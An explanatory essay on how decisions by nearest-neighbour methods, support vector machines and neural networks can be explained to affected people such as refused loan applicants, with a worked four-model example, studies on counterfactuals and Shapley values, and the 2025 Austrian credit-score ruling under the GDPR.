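# Explaining the decisions of neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines to the people they affect

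## The people who need an explanation and how the three methods decide

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that studies how to tell people why a model gave a particular output. How hard that is depends partly on the kind of model. Three long-established kinds are k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which compares a new case with stored ones; the support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two classes; and the neural network, which passes a case through layers of simple calculations. All three can return a refusal for the same loan application, but the explanation a bank could truthfully give depends on which model it used.

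Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, wrote a scenario for an experiment in which Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, applies for a loan to renovate her home. A few hours later the bank refuses, citing her credit score and financial history. Jane has always been careful with money, and she wonders whether the real reason was her age, her retirement or something else in her file.

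Jane is the affected person, meaning that the decision is about her and she neither built the model nor runs it. The designer is the team that chose and trained the model and has to account for its decisions, including Jane's refusal. The designer wants to know whether the model relies on sensible patterns and where it will fail, and can run as many test cases as it takes to find out. Often there is also an operator, such as a loan officer or a doctor, who works with the output day to day and needs to know when to overrule it. Jane has only one decision and a short letter to go on.

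Explanation tools developed around the needs of model designers. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, observed that developers were using them to debug models, and that much of the research had yet to reach end users or regulators. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 publications and sorted nine goals of explanation by audience. Data scientists and domain experts wanted to know whether a model would work on another problem. Fairness was a goal for affected people and regulators. Only one goal, getting information out of the model, was shared by every audience.

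*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 people who had little or no experience of AI. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, and half a health wristband for elderly care. Some were likely operators of the system (job counsellors, care workers, a doctor) and others were likely subjects of its decisions. They could ask anything before voting on whether to adopt the system, and they asked 388 questions. Many of the technical questions came up only after the interviewer handed over a list of samples. By contrast, most of the 31 questions about which facts about a person the system considers came unprompted, and 28 of them concerned the employment algorithm, the system that would judge people. Only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular case, but nobody in the study had just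 been refused anything, so that count probably understates the interest.

Someone who has been refused needs, at a minimum, to be able to spot a mistake. *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, asks that an explanation be clear enough for a consumer to tell whether the decision was based on inaccurate information. In the organisation's 2024 survey, *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms*, 83% of respondents said they would want to know what information a program had used to decide whether to interview them for a job, and 91% wanted a way to correct it.

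Several different things can keep Jane from finding out. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. Another is technical illiteracy: the information is available, but the person cannot read it. The last arises from the workings of learned models at the scale at which people use them, and it can defeat an expert who has the code, the data and plenty of time. Secrecy and illiteracy do not depend much on the method. A bank can withhold a list of neighbours as easily as a table of network weights, and courts can order disclosure of either, as a 2025 ruling on an Austrian credit score illustrates. The opacity of the learned model itself is what a designer changes by choosing one method over another, and it is the form at issue here. (Burrell's own examples, a spam filter and a network that reads handwritten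 digits, come up again below.)

### How each method reaches a decision

Suppose a bank has a file of past applicants s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Each sᵢ is a list of features, the inputs a model uses, such as income or number of missed payments. Each also has a label yᵢ, which is +1 if the applicant repaid and −1 if not. For a new applicant x, the bank has the same kinds of features but no label.

k-NN takes a vote:

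label(x) = sign( Σ yᵢ ), summed over the k stored cases closest to x

In plain words: find the k past applicants most like this one and go with the majority. With an odd k there are no ties. "Closest" needs a distance metric, a formula for how far apart two cases are, and the usual choice is the straight-line distance:

d(sᵢ, x) = √( Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − xⱼ)² )

Here j runs over the features. Training k-NN amounts to storing all the cases, and it learns no weight for any feature. But whoever chooses the units in effect weights the features, and so influences who counts as similar to Jane. For example, a difference of 2,000 in annual income swamps a difference of three missed payments unless the designer rescales the features first.

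An SVM computes a score and approves the application when the score is above zero:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(sᵢ, x) + b

K is the kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. Each stored case pushes the total towards its own label, and the push is stronger when its weight αᵢ is larger or it is more similar to x. The bias b shifts the result up or down. Training looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, while tolerating some cases on the wrong side. This usually sets αᵢ to exactly zero for many of the stored cases. The SVM needs to keep only the rest, called support vectors, and their weights; the bank could delete the other cases without changing any later decision. Support vectors tend to be borderline applicants near the boundary, so they are an odd choice for showing someone what a typical refusal looks like.

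Like the k-NN vote, the formula adds up the labels of past cases. k-NN gives one vote to each of the k nearest cases and none to the rest, whereas an SVM with, say, the Gaussian kernel, K(sᵢ, x) = exp(−γ d(sᵢ, x)²), gives every support vector a vote that shrinks with distance. The constant γ sets how quickly it shrinks.

With the linear kernel, K(sᵢ, x) = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xⱼ, something convenient happens. Changing the order of the two sums gives:

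f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ + b, where wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ

With a linear kernel, the support vectors combine into one weight wⱼ per feature. The bank can then discard the support vectors and read the model as a points table that adds a fixed number of points for each unit of income and subtracts a fixed number for each missed payment. A Gaussian kernel doesn't allow this. An extra 1,000 of income can raise one applicant's score and lower another's, so no single number describes the effect of income.

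A neural network alternates weighted sums with a nonlinear step g:

h₁ = g(W₁x + c₁), h₂ = g(W₂h₁ + c₂), and so on, ending in f(x) = w·h + b

The entries of h₁ and h₂ are hidden units, intermediate numbers between input and output, and the h in the final sum is the last layer of them. The network takes several weighted sums of the features, applies g to each, takes weighted sums of the results, and repeats until one number is left. A common g replaces every negative number with zero. Without g, W₂(W₁x + c₁) + c₂ multiplies out to a single weighted sum of the original features, and the network would be no more flexible than a linear SVM. Applying g also prevents anyone from multiplying the layers out into one weight per feature. After training, the network keeps only learned weights, so it contains no past applicant that the bank could point to.

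Neural networks vary greatly in size. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a three-layer network on six features of credit applicants and got 73% accuracy, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had in mind networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

### Four forms of explanation

People can read a few models directly, such as a linear SVM written as a points table. For the rest, designers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training. Either way, the explanation given to the affected person usually takes one of four forms.

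The simplest kind of explanation to describe is a set of similar cases, which shows applicants what happened to past applicants like them. k-NN calculates its decision from these cases. For a network, somebody has to choose a measure of similarity and search for similar cases, and the ones they find may have had no particular influence on the output. The two explanations therefore differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the output.

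A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, for instance "with 4,000 more in income you would have got the loan". Formally, it is a case x′, as close as possible to the original input x, for which the model gives the other answer. Many such cases can exist for one refusal, and the one the applicant sees depends on the distance metric and on which features the designer allows to change. An applicant can't act on advice to be younger, but she might want to know if being younger would have changed the decision.

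A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. If no job and three missed payments together form one, then every applicant with no job and three missed payments is refused, whatever their wealth or age. This is the only one of the four that comes with a guarantee, and it addresses Jane's worry fairly directly. If the bank can produce a sufficient reason that leaves out her age, she would have been refused at any age. The model may still use age in other people's cases.

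Feature attributions give each feature a score for its contribution to one decision. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the expected output moves when feature j appears. Then average over every possible order:

φⱼ = average over orders of [ v(P and j) − v(P) ]

P is the set of features revealed before j, and v(P) is the expected output when only those features are known. The scores add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. Six features can be revealed in 720 orders. Xuan and colleagues took their six from a credit dataset with 23 features, which can be revealed in about 2.6 × 10²² orders. SHAP, the widely used family of methods for computing such scores, therefore relies heavily on shortcuts and estimates.

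People easily mistake one form of explanation for another. Xuan and colleagues told nine people without machine-learning training about Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit whom their network had scored at 31. They showed the participants SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a set of curves tracing how the score changes as one feature varies. The participants mostly understood what each display contained, but they also inferred much that it did not show. Seven of the nine thought the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. Four took a negative attribution as a sign of which way to move the feature, and one reasoned that since three features had contributed negatively, "their values were low and we need to increase them". This does not follow, because an attribution describes a feature's present value and does not show what a higher value would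 do.

Putting all three displays on one screen did not reliably help, because participants chose a favourite and used the others to confirm it. In a follow-up experiment with 316 people, a chatbot that explained what a display could not establish, and then supplied one that could, made people better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The evidence is limited, since there were only nine interviews and the 316 participants saw attributions and curves but no counterfactuals. The mistakes are still specific enough to act on. For example, a bank that sends Jane a list of attributions should expect her to treat it as advice.

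### What people outside the development team want

The 2020 paper by Bhatt and colleagues reports on a day-long workshop with 33 participants from five countries: 15 in machine-learning roles, three designers, six legal experts and nine policymakers. The participants wanted explanations that people can act on, and they judged counterfactuals the most actionable for less expert recipients. But in a discussion of software that screens rental applicants, they expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use explanations to improve their next application, while people already at a disadvantage stayed in a cycle of rejection. They also thought that in health care, any explanation using the training data was unlikely to reach deployment because of privacy rules for medical records in the United States and Europe. This is a problem for k-NN, because its most natural explanation is to show the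 records of a few other people.

Nobody attended that workshop as a refused applicant or a patient. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) now covers their side. In September and October 2025, it asked a nationally representative sample of 4,073 American adults to imagine being refused a loan and tick every type of information they would want. They answered once for a decision made using AI and once for a decision made by people alone. The right-hand column below adds the form of explanation closest to each answer.

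| Information wanted | AI used | People only | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors and how much each mattered | 63% | 61% | Feature attribution |
| A more specific reason, like "three late payments" | 49% | 50% | Sufficient reason |
| What to do differently next time | 48% | 50% | Counterfactual |
| Why each factor is considered a risk | 43% | 39% | None |
| Specific data or rules used | 42% | 39% | None; the bank has to disclose them |
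| A basic reason, like "too much existing debt" | 35% | 37% | Feature attribution, cut to the top item |
| Just the decision | 5% | 6% | None needed |

The two columns of figures are nearly the same, so people do not seem to hold AI to a special standard here. More than four in ten want to know why a factor counts as a risk, and none of the four forms explains that. A model picks up correlations in past data, so the bank has to know from elsewhere why late payers default. The survey did not offer similar cases as an option, so it does not show how people would react to the k-NN style of answer.

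In 2022 Ahn and Alikhani tested that style by having 698 people each read one of six scenarios, Jane's among them, and rank six written explanations. Overall, a complete list of causes ranked highest, which fits the Consumer Reports figures. A brief comparison with others who had received the same outcome came last on every measure. For the loan refusal, however, people preferred the counterfactual and a comparison with somebody who had got the loan. One likely reason for the difference from the survey is that survey respondents could tick every box, whereas ranking forced a choice. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves rather than deriving them from a model, so the experiment measures what people like to read and provides little evidence about what they would correctly understand.

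Even so, it raises a difficulty for nearest neighbours. k-NN refuses an applicant when most of the k neighbours carry the unfavourable label. The cases behind a refusal are therefore mainly the kind that readers liked least, and the k neighbours may not include the successful applicant with whom readers would rather compare themselves.

### The conventional ranking

The standard view has long been that k-NN is transparent, SVMs are opaque and neural networks are the most opaque. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, covers part of this ranking but does not mention k-NN. Muehlhauser summarised what he called one common view, quoting Nusser, who wrote in 2009 about safety-related applications. Nusser held that SVMs and neural networks predict well but are "usually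 hard to interpret", while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually limited in their predictions.

The 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues grades models on three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole model, decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, and algorithmically transparent if mathematical analysis can establish how it will behave. k-NN can reach all three levels, and post-hoc explanation is "not needed" for it. SVMs and multi-layer neural networks reach none, and the survey prescribes post-hoc methods for both.

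According to the survey, a large k puts k-NN beyond what a person can simulate, and complicated features or distance functions stop it from being decomposable, while a single-unit network counts as simulatable. Nusser's categories also overlap, since a linear SVM is both an SVM and a linear model and so belongs on both sides. The survey's blanket mark against SVMs is also hard to reconcile with its definition of algorithmic transparency. Deep networks fail that definition because training searches an error surface that nobody can fully observe, but SVM training is a convex problem with no false optima to get stuck in, and mathematicians understand it well.

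Both sources put neural networks and SVMs together in the opaque group, and neither ranks networks below SVMs. The idea that networks are the least transparent rests on separate remarks about them, such as Kurd's complaint, quoted by Muehlhauser, that a network's behaviour is "scattered across its weights and links". Muehlhauser also had doubts about the whole scheme. He asked how transparency changes with scale, whether the usual families of methods are the right units to compare, and how much depends on the interface used to inspect the system.

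A deeper reason for caution is that the ranking mostly concerns whether someone can follow the calculation, which is what a designer would ask, whereas Jane asked whether her age had counted against her. If the ranking also holds for her question, a bank using k-NN should be able to tell her more about her refusal than one using an SVM, and one using a neural network should be able to tell her the least.

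## One loan refusal under four models: a worked example

We can test this expectation on a single refusal, using a loan file small enough to check by hand. The applicants are invented, and each is described by income and debt, in that order, in units of 10,000. Three past applicants repaid: A(4,1), B(3,2) and C(2,1). Three defaulted: D(1,3), E(2,4) and F(0,2). The new applicant is X(1,2). The bank has four models to choose from and approves a loan only if the chosen model's score is above zero.

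### Four models, one refusal

**3-NN.** The squared distances from X are 1 to D, 1 to F, 2 to C and 4 to B, and E and A are further away. The three nearest neighbours are D, F and C. Two of them defaulted and one repaid, so the majority vote is for default. The score is the number of repaid votes minus the number of defaulted votes, divided by 3, which gives (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

**Linear SVM.** The widest-margin line through these six cases gives

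f = (2/3)(income − debt) + 1/3

B and C each score exactly 1 and the three defaulters each score exactly −1, so these five lie on the edges of the margin. A scores 2.33, and the bank could delete A without moving the boundary. X scores −0.33.

The **Gaussian kernel machine** uses K = exp(−squared distance/2), with a weight of 1 on each of B, C, D and F and no bias. For X, the four terms sum to 0.14 + 0.37 − 0.61 − 0.61 = −0.71.

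**Neural network.** There are two hidden units, one for income above 1 and one for debt above 1:

f = 2 max(0, income − 1) − max(0, debt − 1)

X gets nothing from the first and loses 1 on the second, for a score of −1.

The last two models have hand-picked weights to keep the arithmetic short, so the kernel machine has the form of an SVM but is not the one that training would produce. All four models classify the six past applicants correctly, and 3-NN does so even if each applicant is left out of their own vote. All four also refuse X, so on this record the bank has no reason to prefer one model to another.

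### What X would have to change

Counterfactuals are easiest to find by changing one feature at a time. Suppose X's debt stays at 2 and only income rises. The linear SVM approves when (2/3)(income − 2) + 1/3 is positive, which means an income above 1.5. The network approves when 2(income − 1) exceeds 1, which also means an income above 1.5. Under 3-NN, an applicant with an income of 1.5 is equally far from B and F. Just above that, B replaces F among the three nearest and the vote changes to approval. In the Gaussian model, B and F are mirror images around an income of 1.5, and so are C and D, so the four terms cancel at 1.5 and the score is positive above it. Whichever model the bank uses, it can truthfully write that X would have got the loan with an income just over 15,000.

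The models no longer agree when income stays at 1 and only debt falls. The linear SVM approves the loan when debt is below 1.5. The Gaussian model approves it below about 1.27, a threshold found by numerical search because there is no neat solution. 3-NN approves it below 0.5, where B becomes closer than D. The network refuses even an applicant with no debt, because at an income of 1 the first term is zero and the second can only subtract, so the score never rises above zero.

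The closest counterfactual in the strict sense allows both features to change, and it is different for each of the four models. The last column shows the smallest change, measured in straight-line distance, that reaches the decision boundary. Approval requires a slightly larger change.

| Model | Score of X | Income needed, debt at 2 | Debt needed, income at 1 | Closest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
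| 3-NN | −0.33 | above 1.5 | below 0.5 | income +0.50 |
| Linear SVM | −0.33 | above 1.5 | below 1.5 | income +0.25, debt −0.25 |
| Gaussian | −0.71 | above 1.5 | below about 1.27 | income +0.34, debt −0.23 |
| Network | −1.00 | above 1.5 | no reduction is enough | income +0.40, debt −0.20 |

An income of 1 is a sufficient reason for the network's refusal, because it guarantees that outcome whatever the debt. Under the other three models, neither income nor debt alone guarantees refusal. The network therefore gives the shortest and firmest explanation here, despite having the worst reputation for opacity, but only because it is tiny and happens to have a corner exactly at X's income.

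These differences matter once X acts on the advice. Suppose the bank uses the linear SVM, tells X to get the debt below 1.5, and replaces the model while X is paying it down. X comes back with a debt of 1.4. The old model would have approved the loan, but any of the other three would refuse it. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. The standard remedy is to recommend a larger change that will still be enough under most replacement models, but they found that this pushes people towards the profile of the majority and widens gaps between groups. They propose that the lender carry part of the burden by choosing, from equally good replacement models, one under which the earlier advice still works.

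An applicant may also assume the advice covers more than it does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that someone told to raise one figure will expect a larger rise to work too, and will expect small changes in other figures not to matter. The second expectation is easily wrong. If X's income rises to 1.6 but the debt also rises slightly, to 2.25, 3-NN still approves the loan and the other three models refuse it. Günther and colleagues want lenders to state, next to each counterfactual, how much the other features can change before it no longer holds.

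An invented example can show that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured this on German credit records with 24 linear models of similar accuracy. At least half of the models rejected each applicant studied, and each applicant could change their features by a total distance of 2 standard deviations. When the models were taken one at a time, a successful change existed in 92.5% of cases on average, but a single change that satisfied all 24 existed for only 57.2% of applicants. With a distance of 5, nearly everyone could satisfy every model, so a safer recommendation was usually available, but the applicant had to change much more. The 24 models were all linear and differed far less from one another than the four here.

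### How much of the refusal is due to debt

X might ask a different question: how much did the debt count? Shapley values answer that. With n features, and with the orders grouped by which features come before j, the average over orders becomes

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v is as before. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With two features, each fraction is one half.

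The formula doesn't specify what value the model should receive in place of an unknown feature. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) listed several methods in use and showed that they give very different results. They recommend baseline Shapley, which takes the values of unknown features from one reference case. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the reference case.

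The reference is an applicant at (3,1), whom all four models approve. Moving from this applicant to X lowers income from 3 to 1 and raises debt from 1 to 2. These changes can happen in either order, so the calculation needs the model's score at four points.

| Model | Score at (3,1) | Score at (1,1) | Score at (3,2) | Score at X | Income's part | Debt's part | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
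| 3-NN | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −1.33 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Linear SVM | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −1.33 | −0.67 | 33% |
| Gaussian | 1.19 | 0.19 | 1.27 | −0.71 | −1.49 | −0.40 | 21% |
| Network | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 | −1.00 | 20% |

For the linear SVM, raising the debt while income is still 3 lowers the score from 1.67 to 1.00, and raising it after income has dropped lowers the score from 0.33 to −0.33. The fall is 0.67 either way, so debt accounts for a third of the total fall of 2. The order makes no difference in a linear model, but it does in the Gaussian one. There, raising the debt first increases the score by 0.09, because (3,2) is exactly B's position, while raising it second lowers the score by 0.90. The average is a loss of 0.40.

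So debt accounts for anything from none to a third of the refusal, depending on the model. These percentages also match the counterfactuals poorly. Under 3-NN, debt gets 0%, yet a debt below 0.5 reverses the refusal. The percentage doesn't reflect this because it is calculated using only debts of 1 and 2. Under the network, debt gets 20%, yet no reduction in debt would reverse the refusal. Anyone who reads the percentages as advice, as several participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues did, would be misled under both models.

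Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, used similar small tables to show that this is a general problem. In one, three yes/no features produce a score, and a score of at least 1 triggers a decision. The third feature has the largest Shapley value, 10 against 6 for each of the others, but it never affects the decision because it only adds to scores that have already passed the threshold. One response is to compute the values on the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. For X, debt's share then becomes 0% under 3-NN and the network and 50% under the other two. This corrects the network's misleading 20%, but debt still has no role under 3-NN. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also constructed two decision rules with identical Shapley values, one requiring two features to change together and the other needing only one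 of them to change, so an applicant can't tell from a list of weights which rule applies.

The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of model. If the bank compares X with B, a real customer who repaid, debt gets 0% under all four models because B and X have the same debt. If it compares X with a debt-free applicant at (3,0) instead, debt's share under the same models is 25% for 3-NN, 50% for the linear SVM, about 9% for the Gaussian model and still 20% for the network.

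In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same effect in simulated credit files, using a model that adds up many small decision trees. They compared each refused applicant with people who had narrowly passed, first a random sample and then those most similar to the applicant. The main reason for refusal changed for 32% of applicants. In one case, which they picked because the change was so large, the contribution of late payments to the score gap fell from 1.87 to 0.61, while that of existing credit use rose from −0.07 to 1.14. The official guidance to Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, describes comparisons with applicants who just passed and with all applicants, so a lender can send different reasons for the same refusal, all correctly calculated.

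A better choice of definition may not help people much in practice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with eight versions of the Shapley value, completing 3,735 reviews in all. No version made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The participants were operating a system, so the result does not carry over directly to someone in X's position, who has no decision to make about the case and only wants to understand it.

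### A feature with no slope

Many explanation methods for neural networks start from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes very slightly. The gradient for income is undefined at X's income of 1, because the first hidden unit becomes active there and the score's slope jumps from 0 to 2. This example therefore uses a slightly poorer applicant, with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 2. For this applicant, the first hidden unit outputs max(0, −0.1) = 0, and a small change in income in either direction leaves that output at zero. So the network's gradient is 0 for income and −1 for debt.

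At this income, paying off the entire debt still leaves the score at zero and the loan refused, whereas raising income above 1.5 gets it approved. The gradient is therefore misleading as an explanation of the decision, because it suggests that debt is the whole problem and income is irrelevant. It correctly describes the effect of small changes, but the applicant needs a large change to get the loan.

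*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an even smaller example, a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation would give the input no credit for the rise. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) extends the warning to the smoother units common in language models, which can be nearly flat over a wide range. Gradients are also used to make many of the heat maps that mark the important parts of an image, which come up below with a digit reader and a chest X-ray classifier.

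This problem is extreme for nearest neighbours. The vote of 3-NN changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero for every feature almost everywhere. Jabbari had the same problem with decision trees and had to use a different kind of algorithm to search for changes.

The flat region does not affect Shapley values in this way, because they switch each feature from its reference value to the applicant's in one step. For the applicant at (0.9, 2) they give income −4 and debt −1, the same as for X. But they may not be the better guide in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reports experiments on trained networks in which SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path from a reference, were close to random guessing at identifying what people should change. On simple tabular data, plain gradients could do better than either. Gradients can still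 fail in flat regions like the one at 0.9, but how often applicants land in one depends on the network.

### Which explanation the bank owes

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman asked how anyone can tell which explanation is correct when several equally good models explain the data differently. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) applies his question to advice for individuals, since a recommendation computed from one model may fail under equally accurate rivals. For a refusal that has already happened, the truthful explanation is the one that fits the model the bank used. A lower debt would have been enough under the linear SVM but not under the network, and X should be told whichever is true of the bank's model. But the six past cases gave the bank no reason to choose one of these models over the other, so X's explanation depends partly on a choice that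 will not appear in any explanation of the model.

The conventional ranking is uninformative for an example this small. Every calculation above takes a few lines, and the only awkward one is finding the Gaussian model's crossing point, which needs a numerical search. Of the four models, 3-NN has the most natural explanation, which refers to D, F and C, but that explanation does not include the threshold of 0.5. Someone has to work the threshold out from the distances, as they would have to work it out for the other models.

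With two features, exact Shapley values took four evaluations of each model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that n features give 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, so a credit file with 23 features would need about 8.4 million evaluations per refusal for a single reference applicant. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Decision trees have a fast exact method for one version of the values. The spam filter and drug screen examples below discuss exact values for real SVMs.

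Large files also contain features that carry much the same information, such as income and rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features overlap. In its simulations, two features with equal true effects swapped places in SHAP rankings close to half the time. When a bank reports the top reason for a refusal, the choice between two such features may therefore be nearly random.

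A reader can also draw all four boundaries in this example on paper and see that no isolated pocket of refusals lies just beyond the recommended income, but nobody can do that with 23 features. Günther and colleagues argue that for a sufficiently complex model, a counterfactual or a set of SHAP values alone gives no reliable information about how the model treats even slightly different applicants.

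Finally, hand-picked weights cannot show how much trained networks differ from one another. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in random details such as the starting weights. Networks of nearly equal accuracy often gave the same answer even though gradient-based and other attributions pointed to different features, and on data in table form the starting weights generally had the largest effect. For up to about half of the test images in one set of small colour photographs, at least two of these networks gave different labels. The networks were small by current standards, and the paper warns that differing attributions do not prove that the networks compute their answers differently. The hidden units in the example have an obvious meaning, income above 1 and debt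 above 1, because somebody wrote them that way, but training does not attach such descriptions to the units of a real network.

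## What a refused customer must be told: the Austrian credit-score ruling of 2025

A bank that can choose between several truthful explanations may prefer the one that reveals least, so it matters what the law lets an applicant demand. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerns a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused to enter into or extend the contract because an automated assessment had found the customer, CK, not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Bisnode, a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

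CK wanted to know how the agency had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects on them is fully automated. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court held that nobody could understand a score from that. The agency provided nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough.

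CK challenged the city before Vienna's administrative court, which had to specify what the agency had to tell CK, precisely enough for an enforcement officer to check. In its reference to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) noted that the agency's information gave CK a particularly high credit rating, although the operator had refused the contract because of a poor one. The Vienna court thought it highly probable that the information was false. CK therefore needed an intelligible explanation and a way to check whether it was true.

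### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed a university professor to say what the agency would have to disclose. The expert asked for four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula that produced it;
- the number that the formula assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same number, including the intervals on either side of CK's own.

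To let CK check all this, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after.

CK would learn a lot from the list. If the formula assigns one number to ages 25 to 34 and another to ages 35 to 44, a customer aged 33 can see what age contributed and what a slightly higher age would have contributed. But the expert was evidently picturing a points table, in which each factor has its own number and the formula combines them. A linear SVM can provide every item on the list, but a Gaussian SVM, a neural network and k-NN can't, because they have no fixed number for each factor.

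The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information of this kind was the minimum a customer must be given. It also asked whether the explanation must let the customer contest the decision effectively and verify that the explanation is accurate. Finally, it asked what happens when the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand from the company a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The court thus did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) had drawn the same distinction in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*: a company can be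 transparent by releasing information as it stands, but somebody usually has to rework it before a layperson can understand it.

The judges also held that the company must explain its calculation, however complex, and that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. They derived this from the purpose of the right to an explanation. The GDPR allows people to contest an automated decision and to give their own view, and they cannot do either without understanding the reasons for it.

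The court suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not call it that. The court offered it as one possibility for the national judges to consider, not as a rule that a counterfactual always satisfies the law. A single counterfactual would also do little to meet the requirement to explain which data the company used. If the agency tells CK that a higher income would have changed the result, she learns that income mattered but not whether her address or sex did too. She would need at least a list of the inputs as well.

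The court held that CK's general right to see her own data entitled her to the profile that the agency had actually sent to the operator. The agency also had to explain why that profile contradicted the result it had reported to her.

A company that invokes trade secrets must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would endanger a business secret, but the judges held that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion. The same procedure applies when an explanation contains personal data about third parties, as a nearest-neighbour explanation may.

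### What the Austrian authorities and courts did next

Two weeks later the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough and that an agency's answer had to address the individual's own case. It said agencies could explain how different data would have changed the result, and it reminded them that it could impose fines.

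CK's case went back to Vienna, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves national judges to apply it. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had suspended another complainant's case until the Court of Justice decided CK's, and it gave judgment in that case on 28 May 2025. *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, published by PPC Land, a trade news site for the marketing industry, reports that the agency at first denied making automated decisions. (The agency appears to be the same one as in CK's case, since both sets of papers give the same date for its merger.) During the proceedings it emerged that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 for this person, meaning "very good creditworthiness". The agency pleaded trade secrets but never specified which information was secret, and it did not submit the material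 despite repeated requests. The court rejected the plea and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring.

Later rulings made the right harder to use. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a score was poor, but the lower court had not established that it had refused him anything. The agency argued that the law could not cover a score that had "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" contributed to a decision. The judges agreed, as they had in a line of cases since December 2025. A credit score can itself count as an automated decision, as the Court of Justice had held in 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, but only if it played a decisive part in a concrete decision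 that significantly affected the person.

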